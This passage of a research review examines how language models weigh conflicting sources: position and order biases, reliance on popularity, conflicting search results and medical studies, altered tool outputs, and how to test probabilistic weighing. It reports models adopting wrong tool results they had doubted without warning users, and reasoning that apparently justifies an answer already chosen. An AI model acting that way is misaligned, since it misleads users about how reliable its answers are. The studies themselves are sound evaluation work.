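The table shows how far each change shifted the models' choices, in percentage points. A positive text-order effect means a model favoured whatever came first, and a negative effect means it favoured whatever came last.

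| Model | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |

GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 responded strongly to event time and hardly at all to text order, as they should. Text order also had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, but that model made little use of event time, so a small order effect alone doesn't show good judgement. Text order affected InternVL3.5-14B more than twice as much as event time did.

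For Qwen3.5-27B, one can work back from the published effects to narrow ranges for the underlying choices:

| Chose the reported place (percent) | Reports before the record | Reports after the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about 08:00 | 0–4 | 49–53 |
| Reports about 12:00 | 58–62 | 96–100 |

When the outdated reports came last, the model followed them about half the time, even though a trusted record from two hours later contradicted them. It almost never made this mistake when the same reports came first, so no weighting of the sources could justify it.

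The effect of order can depend on whether the reports are current, which an average can hide. GPT-5.4's order effect was only −1.7 points when the reports were out of date, but −26.0 when they were current. It apparently relied on order when the evidence didn't settle the answer. This pattern didn't hold for Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had larger order effects with outdated reports. The effects were also smaller in the 80 scenarios written in more natural prose, at −31.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.9 for Qwen3.5-9B.

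### Adding text before the question

Zhang and colleagues made Qwen models rely more on track records by inserting additional prompt text between the evidence and the question. These additions also changed the effect of text order. The table covers all 500 scenarios, so its baselines differ slightly from the figures above.

| Text-order effect (points) | Original | Sham | Restatement | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
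|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 34.9 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −41.8 | −16.0 | −6.6 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −26.7 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |

The sham, which contained only source labels and filler, more than halved the order effect in both 27B models but doubled it in the 9B model. It shifted all three models 15 to 26 points towards the text that came first, which reduces the bias of a model that favours the last text and increases the bias of one that favours the first. A likely reason for the shift is that the filler separated the last piece of evidence from the question, so it lost the advantage of being the most recent text.

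In all three models, the order effect was 8 to 14 points smaller with the ledger of relevant facts than with the sham, which was filler of about the same length.

The rule for weighing evidence includes an instruction that text order alone should not decide which claim is better supported. Adding the rule to the ledger changed the order effect by less than 1 point in each model. The 27B models had little bias left to remove, but the 9B model still had a 26-point order effect, so the instruction did not work on it.

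### From the lost middle to the first passage

Nelson Liu and colleagues made position effects widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They varied where the one document containing the answer appeared among the retrieved documents. Accuracy was typically highest when that document came at the beginning or end and lowest when it came in the middle. For Llama-2-7B, one of the smaller models, accuracy was higher only when the document came at the end.

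*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeats this design with eight newer models, 20 documents per question and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap was 3.1 points in English and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish.

The smallest of these gaps may be noise. The measure subtracts the lowest of five accuracies from the highest, so it's positive even if no position is consistently better. If moving the document switched a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, but in no consistent direction, the expected gap would still be about 2 points.

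The same study tested multiple-choice questions by moving the correct option, and position effects were often larger there. Asking a model to think step by step reduced the gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4, but made no difference in GPT-5.2. Even with this prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English. According to the study, models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias.

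Position effects remain large in some settings. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about a picture using retrieved Wikipedia passages. They moved only the correct passage and kept the others in the same order. With ten passages, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 16 to 26 points more accurate when the correct passage came first than when it came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, was right 45.2 percent of the time with the correct passage first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last. Accuracy fell from beginning to end instead of following a U-shaped curve. A 32-billion-parameter version still had a gap of 10.5 points.

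Having a correct passage in first place helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than having a second correct passage. On 240 questions that had two passages containing the answer, the model was right 50.8 percent of the time with one of them in first place, but only 41.7 percent with both in fifth and tenth place. The two passages usually came from the same Wikipedia article, so the second added little evidence, but their position still should not have mattered so much.

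Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found no such preference in three text models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts contained ten documents, with average lengths of roughly 50 to 90 words. To estimate each document's influence on an answer, they left out different combinations of documents and measured how the probabilities of the answer's words changed. The first documents had the most influence when the documents were in the search engine's order, but influence was spread evenly over the positions when the order was random, even though the prompt described the documents as ranked by relevance. The early documents' advantage in the sorted prompts therefore came mostly from their content.

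### What could reconcile the results

Randl and colleagues suggest that their prompts were short enough for the models to process completely. The number of documents can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found large effects with ten passages. The pictures can't be the whole explanation either, because removing them from the same questions did not shrink the gap.

Competition between passages may explain more. Liu and colleagues filled the other nine places with the highest-ranked wrong passages, which are often on similar topics and can contain a plausible answer. When the correct passage came last, more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors were answers that appeared in one of these passages but not in the correct one. In Randl and colleagues' prompts, a few documents typically had a strong influence and the rest had very little, which suggests that content usually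 made the choice easy. Position may therefore matter mainly when several documents seem to answer the question, much as order affected GPT-5.4 only when the reports were current.

The size of the gap depends on the type of question. The three models that had gaps of 16 to 26 points on questions about pictures had gaps of only 5 to 7 points on a standard set of text questions. The two studies also used different measures, accuracy and average influence, so a modest position effect could show up in the first but not the second.

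The order of passages can matter even when none of them are wrong. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tested every ordering of the relevant documents for each question and found that performance varied substantially with the order for several models. The search engine's order isn't always the best. *OpenDecoder* (2026), which trains models to use information about document quality, got better results after reversing the document order during training, which put the highest-ranked documents closest to the question.

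### How position can look like take-the-best

When documents are sorted from best to worst, a model's preference for the first one can look like a preference for the best one. Liu and colleagues showed this by putting the correct passage last and examining the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B took from the other passages. When the wrong passages were in the search engine's order, 56 percent of these answers came from the top-ranked one, as if the model were following the best-ranked source.

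They then reversed the order of the wrong passages. Of 190 such answers, 73 now came from the lowest-ranked passage, which was now first, and only 7 from the top-ranked one. The model had been following position rather than rank. Search rank measures relevance, not reliability, but sorting sources by accuracy confounds position with accuracy in the same way.

A slight preference for the first report can make a compensatory model look lexicographic. Suppose a model adds the weights in case A correctly, with 2.20 for yes and 2.64 for no, but gives the first report an extra 0.5, about the weight of a source that is right 62 percent of the time. If the best source comes first, the total for yes rises to 2.70 and the model answers yes. It also answers yes in case B, so it matches take-the-best in both cases. If the best source comes last, the extra weight goes to a source that reports no, and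 the model answers no in case A.

A preference for the last report can make the same model look like it is tallying. When the best source comes first and the last report gets an extra weight of 1, the answer "no" wins case B by 2.25 to 2.20 and also wins case A. If the first report always comes from the best source, a regression can't separate the weight of the position from the weight of the source, even with more answers.

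### Fame and word associations

A model can also rely on surface cues over its own knowledge. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They separately asked each model for the numbers, such as each river's length. Comparing a model's own numbers gave the right answer considerably more often than asking it to choose.

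To see what the models were using instead, Lehmann and colleagues predicted their choices with a regression on surface cues. The regression used which of the two things was more popular, measured by page views, and which name was more closely associated with words such as "longest". It could also pick up a preference for the first or second name in the question. The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, but the numbers were more predictive for larger models.

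Order had the strongest effect of the three surface cues. In a subset of questions where the cues varied independently, Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position the model preferred. Popularity raised the chance of a right answer by about 10 to 25 percent when it pointed to the correct name, and word associations raised it by about 5 to 15 percent.

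Unlike order, popularity is a reasonable cue for someone who doesn't know the numbers, because famous mountains tend to be high. It resembles the recognition step in the original take-the-best, where people choose the city they have heard of. Relying on it is a mistake when better information is available. The largest models relied more on their numbers when these were accurate and far apart, but the smallest showed little sign of this.

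Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points but did not make them fully consistent with their own numbers. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify its choice.

### Relevance, style and language

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models real web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored stylistic features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Relevance is a poor substitute for reliability, since a page can match a question closely and still be wrong.

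A document's language can interfere even with a model's use of relevance. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models English questions with several relevant documents, followed by a statement that one of the documents supported. The models had to cite that document by number. The researchers then translated only the supporting document into one of eight other languages.

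Citation accuracy was lower than in English in all 48 combinations of model and language, by an average of 8 points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili. Gemma-3 27B dropped from 86.2 percent in English to 74.0 percent in Swahili, and Aya23 8B, a model built for many languages, dropped from 60.0 to 22.4 percent. The average loss was greatest when the document was in the middle of the prompt.

These drops could mean that the models understood the translations less well, especially in languages with little training data. A second experiment comes closer to testing preference because it paired a relevant document with an irrelevant one. Accuracy fell when the relevant document was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English, and rose above the English-only level when the languages were swapped. Models can therefore cite an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another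 language, though poorer understanding could still contribute to this.

The preference extends to other languages. When Ki and colleagues translated the questions too, 28 of the 48 combinations had the highest citation accuracy when the supporting document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. This may be partly because the supporting document stood out. But standing out isn't enough to attract citations. The translated document also stood out when the questions were in English, yet the models cited it less accurately.

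## How do models handle conflicting documents and tools?

Models usually find the right fact in search results that disagree, but they handle other kinds of disagreement less well. They often present only one side of a contested question, accept weak studies uncritically, or avoid choosing between studies when one side has better evidence. They also pass on many wrong results from tools, including some that they questioned in their own reasoning. These sources seldom come with a stated reliability.

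### Five kinds of disagreement

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule assume that the sources disagree about a question with one right answer. Search results often disagree for other reasons. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 search queries averaging 9.2 results each. Expert annotators sorted the queries by the type of conflict in the results, and each type calls for a different response.

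| Type | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give one clear answer |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, which can all be true |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the sides neutrally |
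| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the most recent information |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

Only the last two types require a choice between sources. For outdated information, the right strategy is close to lexicographic, because one current page should outweigh any number of old ones.

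With a standard prompt, models from 2024 and 2025 included the right answer in 87 to 92 percent of the cases that had one. But they responded in the expected way to only 59 to 68 percent of all queries. Asking models to name the type of conflict before answering raised the second figure by 9 points on average, and telling them the correct type raised it by 24.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the gain from naming the type of conflict came almost entirely from contested questions, where expected responses rose from 36 to 73 percent. On outdated information and misinformation, they rose only from 74.2 to 75.8 percent, a difference of one query out of 67. Naming the type thus led the model to report both sides of a debate more often, but hardly helped it choose between sources.

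Newer models still have difficulty recognising the type of conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type for 70.0 percent of 406 queries, compared with 61.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7 percent. They also tested 11 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Publication dates had no measurable effect on these models' choices, even though one of the five types depends on which pages are out of date.

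Asking for balance may achieve less than asking about the type of conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split answers into single claims and counted those that some retrieved documents support and others contradict. On 100 contested questions, such claims made up 51 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims with an ordinary prompt and 50 percent with either of two prompts that asked for balance. However, the measure may miss some improvement, because when an answer gives each side its own sentence, each sentence is still a claim that some documents contradict.

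### Discounting weak studies

A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question, judges their quality and combines their results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as these reviews from the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that specialises in them. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments. The model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same under the first treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient.

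The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviews on 62.4 percent of the questions. Models did better when reviewers rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when reviewers called the effect uncertain, often giving a definite answer instead. The problem persisted when the prompt told them to describe each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. Medical fine-tuning didn't help, and neither reasoning nor increasing model size beyond 70 billion parameters consistently helped.

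DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's conclusion, and 41 percent of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak findings. That explains the errors when each study reports a benefit but the reviewers consider the studies too small or too biased to rely on.

A review can also reach a different conclusion from all its studies because it combines their estimates. Suppose three independent studies each estimate a benefit of 2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Each estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so no study is statistically significant alone. Combining them with inverse-variance weighting lowers the standard error to 0.69, so the same benefit is now 2.9 standard errors from zero. A model that only repeats the conclusions of single studies would give weak evidence too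 little weight.

The models also had less information than the reviewers. They could read the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract may not mention the flaws that made the reviewers doubt a study.

### Avoiding a choice

Newer models often err in the other direction when they can answer in their own words. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. For 780 of these questions, the studies conflict and the abstracts don't explain why. Reviewers chose the conclusion with the stronger evidence, for example preferring a randomised trial to preliminary findings, and kept only questions where one side was clearly stronger.

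Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached the reviewers' conclusion on only 4 to 34 percent of these questions, even though the prompt identified the type of conflict and explained how to handle it. The strongest models often scored above 85 percent on the other types of question. According to an automated analysis, 69 percent of the failures came from models not committing to a main conclusion.

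A neutral summary would fail this test, but it is the expected response to conflicting research findings in the benchmark by Cattan and colleagues. It is the better response when both sides have equally good evidence, because choosing one would be arbitrary. But when a randomised trial contradicts a preliminary study, giving them equal standing hides the most useful information.

Some mismatches with the reviewers are not clearly errors. The stronger models more often committed to a conclusion that the abstracts supported but the reviewers had ranked lower.

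When a systematic review is among the available sources, relying on it alone is usually right, because it has already combined the studies and adding them again would count them twice. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, using a combined score for correctness and coverage with a maximum of 1. Consumer services such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence scored only 0.36 to 0.52, although they had access to the reviews. The best of eight other systems scored 0.34 when the researchers blocked the reviews. A perfect score isn't realistic, since two medical experts agreed on only 69 percent of judgements about whether a review supported a statement.

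### Wrong results from tools

A tool's output competes with what the model already knows. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models respond when that output is wrong. They altered the results of three tools:

- **Web search:** the results contained a wrong answer that was easy to believe, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
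- **Sub-agent:** a second model's summary of a document contained a false main claim.
- **Code executor:** the result of a calculation was wrong by a factor of up to 2, sometimes with the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is how often the model used the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same rate for only the questions the model had answered correctly without the tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

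| Tool | Correct without the tool (percent) | Adoption rate (percent) | Override rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted the false search result about half the time on a smaller set of questions. Their override rates were 33 to 40 percent.

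These rates don't directly measure bad judgement, because a model that sensibly relies on a usually accurate tool will be wrong whenever an experimenter secretly alters the tool's results.

The clearest mistakes are accepting obviously wrong results. Models adopted unrelated answers from search results, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6 percent of the time. When a calculation was off by a factor of between 2 and 101, they adopted the result 24.5 percent of the time, though a rough estimate would often have revealed the error.

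Models also adopt results they have questioned, much as they adopt invalid puzzle solutions they can reject when asked. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the runs in which they adopted a wrong calculation, and mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Yet across web search and code execution, only 4.2 percent of the final answers with false content included a warning to the user. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) similarly found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised conflicts between memories about a user more reliably than they expressed suitable uncertainty or asked for clarification.

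Whether a model adopts a wrong result can depend on how the result reaches it. Six models adopted wrong calculations from a tool call 40.2 percent of the time, but did so 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the difference was small (75.4 and 77.4 percent). The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so how the output was labeled may not explain the whole effect.

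### What prompts and reliability labels change

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on six models. The first was an instruction to compare the tool's result with the model's own knowledge, the second to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to tell the user about conflicts. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when the tool returned correct results, then how often the model adopted wrong ones.

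| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to verify lowered adoption by 4 to 10 points without reducing accuracy. But the same fault can affect repeated calls to a tool.

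The instruction to compare had a larger effect on search, but it also made models reject correct results. It reduced adoption of wrong search results by 7.8 points and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the search was right. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if the search were wrong more than 30 percent of the time.

Reliability labels had little effect on how often the models adopted false content. The six models adopted it 71.5 percent of the time when the search results carried a reliability score of 0.10, and 73.7 percent when the score was 0.95. The words "Low" and "High" had a slightly larger effect, with rates of 70.3 and 74.9 percent. A model can defensibly make some use of a poor source if it has no better answer, but that doesn't explain why such different scores produced almost the same behaviour.

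Further training on examples of resisting false results didn't reliably help either. In three open-weight models, simple classifiers could distinguish correct from altered calculations almost perfectly using the models' internal activations. As in Laubrock's study of text judgements, the models often didn't use information that was present in their activations.

### When models trust themselves instead

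Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like the opposite problem in *When to Trust Tools?*. They studied open-weight models trained to solve mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning and running Python code. In 40 to 60 percent of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output. In more than half of these conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning rather than the output.

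In one example, a model had to find the squared minimum distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18. Errors in which the model ignored a correct result made up at least 15 percent of all errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

The two studies' results differ partly because they select different cases. Yang and colleagues looked at cases where the tool was wrong, while Xu and colleagues' figures describe cases where the final answer was wrong. Suppose a model and its tool disagree 100 times. The tool is right in 80 cases and the model in 20, and the model follows the tool 80 percent of the time in both groups. It then makes 16 errors by ignoring a correct tool and 16 by following a wrong one, so half of its errors come from keeping its own answer, even though it followed the tool in 80 of the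 100 conflicts.

The tools also fail for different reasons. In the mathematics study, the model writes the code, so a wrong result usually reflects its own mistake in setting up the problem. Doubting the output can then be sensible even though Python calculated correctly. Xu and colleagues therefore used token probabilities to measure how confidently the model wrote the code. Their method prompts the model to trust the result if confidence is high and to rethink otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, so the models had been using their tools poorly, regardless of how the cases were selected.

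The type of tool may affect confidence too. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how sure a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was of its wrong answers. Training it to use web search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 88 to 95 percent on one set of factual questions. Training it to use a code interpreter lowered that confidence from 97 to 87 percent on competition mathematics problems. This result fits the higher adoption rate for search, but it comes from one small model.

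Prior confidence partly explains why models defer more on some questions than on others. In Yang and colleagues' study, models adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. They also adopted wrong results more often for logarithms and exponents than for addition. They deferred more when they were less likely to know the answer, as they should under Bayes' rule.

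But knowing the answer doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer 30B both solved about 93 percent of the calculations without a tool. When the tool returned wrong results, GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4 percent of them and Muse Glimmer only 4.9 percent. Muse Glimmer still adopted 67.7 percent of the false search results, so it was not generally resistant.

A model's results in one setting may be a poor guide to its results in another. In *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicting information, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 80 percent of the personal-assistant tasks but only 7 percent of the tasks in another domain.

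### Reading each source separately

A system can have a model read each source alone and then combine the readings by fixed arithmetic, instead of giving the model all the sources at once. In *Split the Labor*, each reading produces an answer, a reliability category, a reason and a record of where the evidence came from. The reliability category depends on observable features, such as the length of the source and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it. The system does not have the model state its confidence, because such statements are poorly calibrated.

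The proposed arithmetic adds log-likelihood ratios, which generalise the log-odds weights of the weighted additive rule. Let α be the probability that a reading names an answer when that answer is true, and β the probability that it names the answer when it is false. The contributions are:

- reading that names the answer: ln(α/β)
- reading that does not name it: ln((1−α)/(1−β))

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the answer has a prior probability of 0.2. Either two of three readings or two of six name the answer.

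| | Two of three | Two of six |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Two readings that name the answer | +3.01 | +3.01 |
| Readings that do not name it | −2.08 | −8.32 |
| Total | −0.46 | −6.70 |
| Probability | 0.39 | 0.001 |

A rule that only counts supporting sources treats the two cases alike. If it accepts any answer with two supporting sources, it becomes easier to satisfy as the number of sources grows, because it ignores the sources that could have named the answer but did not.

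This calculation depends on whether the other four pages disagree or simply don't address the question. If they don't address it, they should contribute nothing, like the irrelevant page in case B. The two supporting readings then give a probability of 0.83, however many irrelevant pages the search returned. A system that treats irrelevant pages as disagreeing could therefore be off by a factor of several hundred.

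If the model reads each source separately, a source's position has no effect. A person can also check what each source contributed, and the system can decline to answer when the total is too close to zero. The sum still needs a correction for dependence between sources. *Split the Labor* proposes dividing the evidence from related sources by the same factor as in the effective-number formula.

The main drawback of reading sources separately is that the model loses reasoning across them. It can miss that one document corrects another, defines a term that another uses, or explains why two figures differ. When sources give complementary information, the arithmetic may also treat two compatible answers as competing. Giving each reading a summary of earlier sources restores some context but makes the readings dependent. The method also requires estimating the rates α and β from labelled examples,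 and doing so again when the model, prompt or type of document changes. The paper recommends reading all the sources together when they are few, similar in quality and uncontested.

*Split the Labor* derives this pooling rule but did not use it. The system it tested gave separate readings hand-set weights and accepted an answer once their sum reached 1. The task was to identify why each of 33 company cases ended as it did. Separate reading with earlier context had higher precision than reading everything at once (0.82 against 0.65) but lower recall (0.46 against 0.61). With a fallback based on common answers added, the two approaches tied on the overall score. The results therefore don't show whether the pooling rule would combine evidence better than a model does.

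*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a formula for choosing between documents. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. A formula outside the model weights these scores to rank the documents, and the ranking is used to produce the final answer. The scoring is compensatory, since recency can make up for low authority, but the method is close to lexicographic when it favours the top-ranked document over the others.

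On 200 factual conflicts, the formula chose the right source 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent when the model chose directly and 71.2 percent when all five criteria had equal weight. However, the formula gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ more, whether or not those criteria predict which document is right.

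## How should one test whether a model weighs sources correctly?

The most direct test uses cases for which the tester can calculate the correct probability. The tester gives the model all the information used in the calculation and compares the model's probabilities with the correct ones. Some cases should require adding up the evidence and others following the best source, because a model that always uses the same strategy will still get many cases right. A model can also answer accurately while making large errors in weighing, and good results on invented cases may not carry over to real documents.

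### Running the test

1. Decide how often each source is right and how far the sources share their errors.
2. For each case, draw a hidden answer and generate the reports from it.
3. Give the model the reports, the prior probability of each answer, the sources' reliabilities and an account of how the sources depend on one another.
4. Calculate the posterior from the same information.
5. Ask the model for the probability of yes.
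6. Compare the two, then repeat the case with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different order.

Shao and colleagues tested models on dependent reports this way. If step 3 leaves something out, a model may give a wrong probability only because it filled the gap differently from the tester.

A tester can check whether a model adapts to its sources by changing how the sources are related while keeping their reports the same. In the earlier example, a 90 percent source says yes and three 75 percent sources say no. If the three are independent, the odds are 27 to 9 for no. If two of them copied the third, the odds are 9 to 3 for yes. The better answer therefore changes from no to yes, with a posterior of 75 percent in each case.

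A model that always follows the best source is right in 25 percent of the independent cases and 75 percent of the copied ones. A model that counts every report as independent is right in 75 percent of the independent cases and 25 percent of the copied ones. Both average 50 percent, but a tester who tried only the environment that suits a model would see it perform as well as possible.

Informative cases can be rare in random draws, as case A is on the panel of four. Shao and colleagues therefore fixed the number of cases for each pattern of reports, then weighted the results by how often each pattern would occur naturally.

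### Asking for probabilities

The test should ask for a probability, which is more informative than a yes/no answer. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for this probability in a separate conversation that contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers per case.

Averaging matters because a model's written reasoning can lead it to different conclusions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities.

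A model's stated probability might also leave out something that affects its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations. If the probability contained everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis would not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition based on that probability. But adding it reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout and 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

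Smolin and Wilder asked newer models 16 questions about each case. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers did. They also posed the same decision in three equivalent ways:

- act if the probability is above 20 percent
- take a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm.

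The probability at which weaker models chose to act varied with the version, and was often higher for the bet. It varied little for the strongest models. A tester of weaker models should therefore collect choices as well as probabilities, and do so under more than one framing.

### What to measure

**Squared distance from the posterior.** Let q be the model's probability of yes, b the posterior, and the outcome 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model has no information beyond the prompt, then:

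expected (q − outcome)² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The left side is the expected Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would have, and the second is the model's own error. A tester who knows b can measure the model's error without the chance variation in individual outcomes.

**The slope** comes from regressing the model's log-odds on the correct log-odds. A slope of 1 is correct, a lower one means the model underreacts to evidence, and a higher one means it overreacts. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested underreacted. Opposite errors can partly cancel in a single slope, so separate slopes for the prior, for independent reports and for copies are safer. For example, in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on people, stated beliefs shrank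 towards 50 percent although people overreacted to informative signals. Since log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent, the tester has to cap extreme answers. Shao and colleagues capped them at 0.1 and 99.9 percent and checked that a looser cap led to the same conclusions.

**Regret** is the expected loss from the model's choice minus the expected loss from the best choice, so a mistake between nearly equal options adds little. When the reports were independent, Shao and colleagues' instruction to count each source once lowered the expected accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by about 7 percentage points.

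A test of invariance changes the order or wording of the reports, or adds exact duplicates. The answer should change no more than it does when the same prompt is repeated. A model that always answers 50 percent would pass, so the test also needs changes that should affect the answer. Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy of another report, or a paraphrase of another report. Opus and Sol shifted by the correct amount for the new report and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. Claude Haiku 5.5 shifted by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount for the new report.

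### Two invented models with the same accuracy

In this invented example, Model X weighs sources correctly and Model Y treats copies as independent reports. The prior is even, and the three kinds of case are equally common.

| Reports | Correct probability of yes (percent) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent 75 percent sources say yes | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| A 75 percent source says yes, and two others copy it | 75 | 75 | 96 |
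| A 90 percent source says yes, and three independent 75 percent sources say no | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Both models answer yes, yes and no, so their accuracy is the same. For the regret in the next table, assume that a model loses 10 points for a wrong answer and can give up 1 point to check the answer first. Checking is worthwhile if the risk of error is above 10 percent. For the slopes, half of the cases have yes and no swapped.

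| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (percent) | 82 | 82 |
| Mean squared distance | 0 | 0.015 |
| Slope, all cases | 1 | 1.18 |
| Slope, copied reports only | 1 | 3 |
| Average regret (points) | 0 | 0.5 |

The regret comes entirely from the copied reports. Model X loses 1 point by checking them. Model Y estimates a 4 percent risk of error and answers without checking, but the true risk is 25 percent, so it loses 2.5 points on average. Deleting the two copies would also reveal Model Y's mistake, because its probability would fall from 96 to 75 percent while Model X's would stay the same.

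Accuracy doesn't reveal the difference between the models here because the copies never oppose a better source. If the test included the earlier case, in which a 90 percent source disagrees with three copies, Model X would be right 75 percent of the time in that case and Model Y 25 percent.

### What the reference assumes

The calculated posterior is right for a reader who believes the prompt, so the tester should say that the stated reliabilities describe the program that generated the cases. A model may still treat those reliabilities as doubtful and respond less to differences between them, but that would not justify every error. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses someone who suspects that the stated probabilities of the evidence are wrong. Distrust can make that person underreact to surprising evidence from every source, but it cannot make them overreact to such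 evidence from every source.

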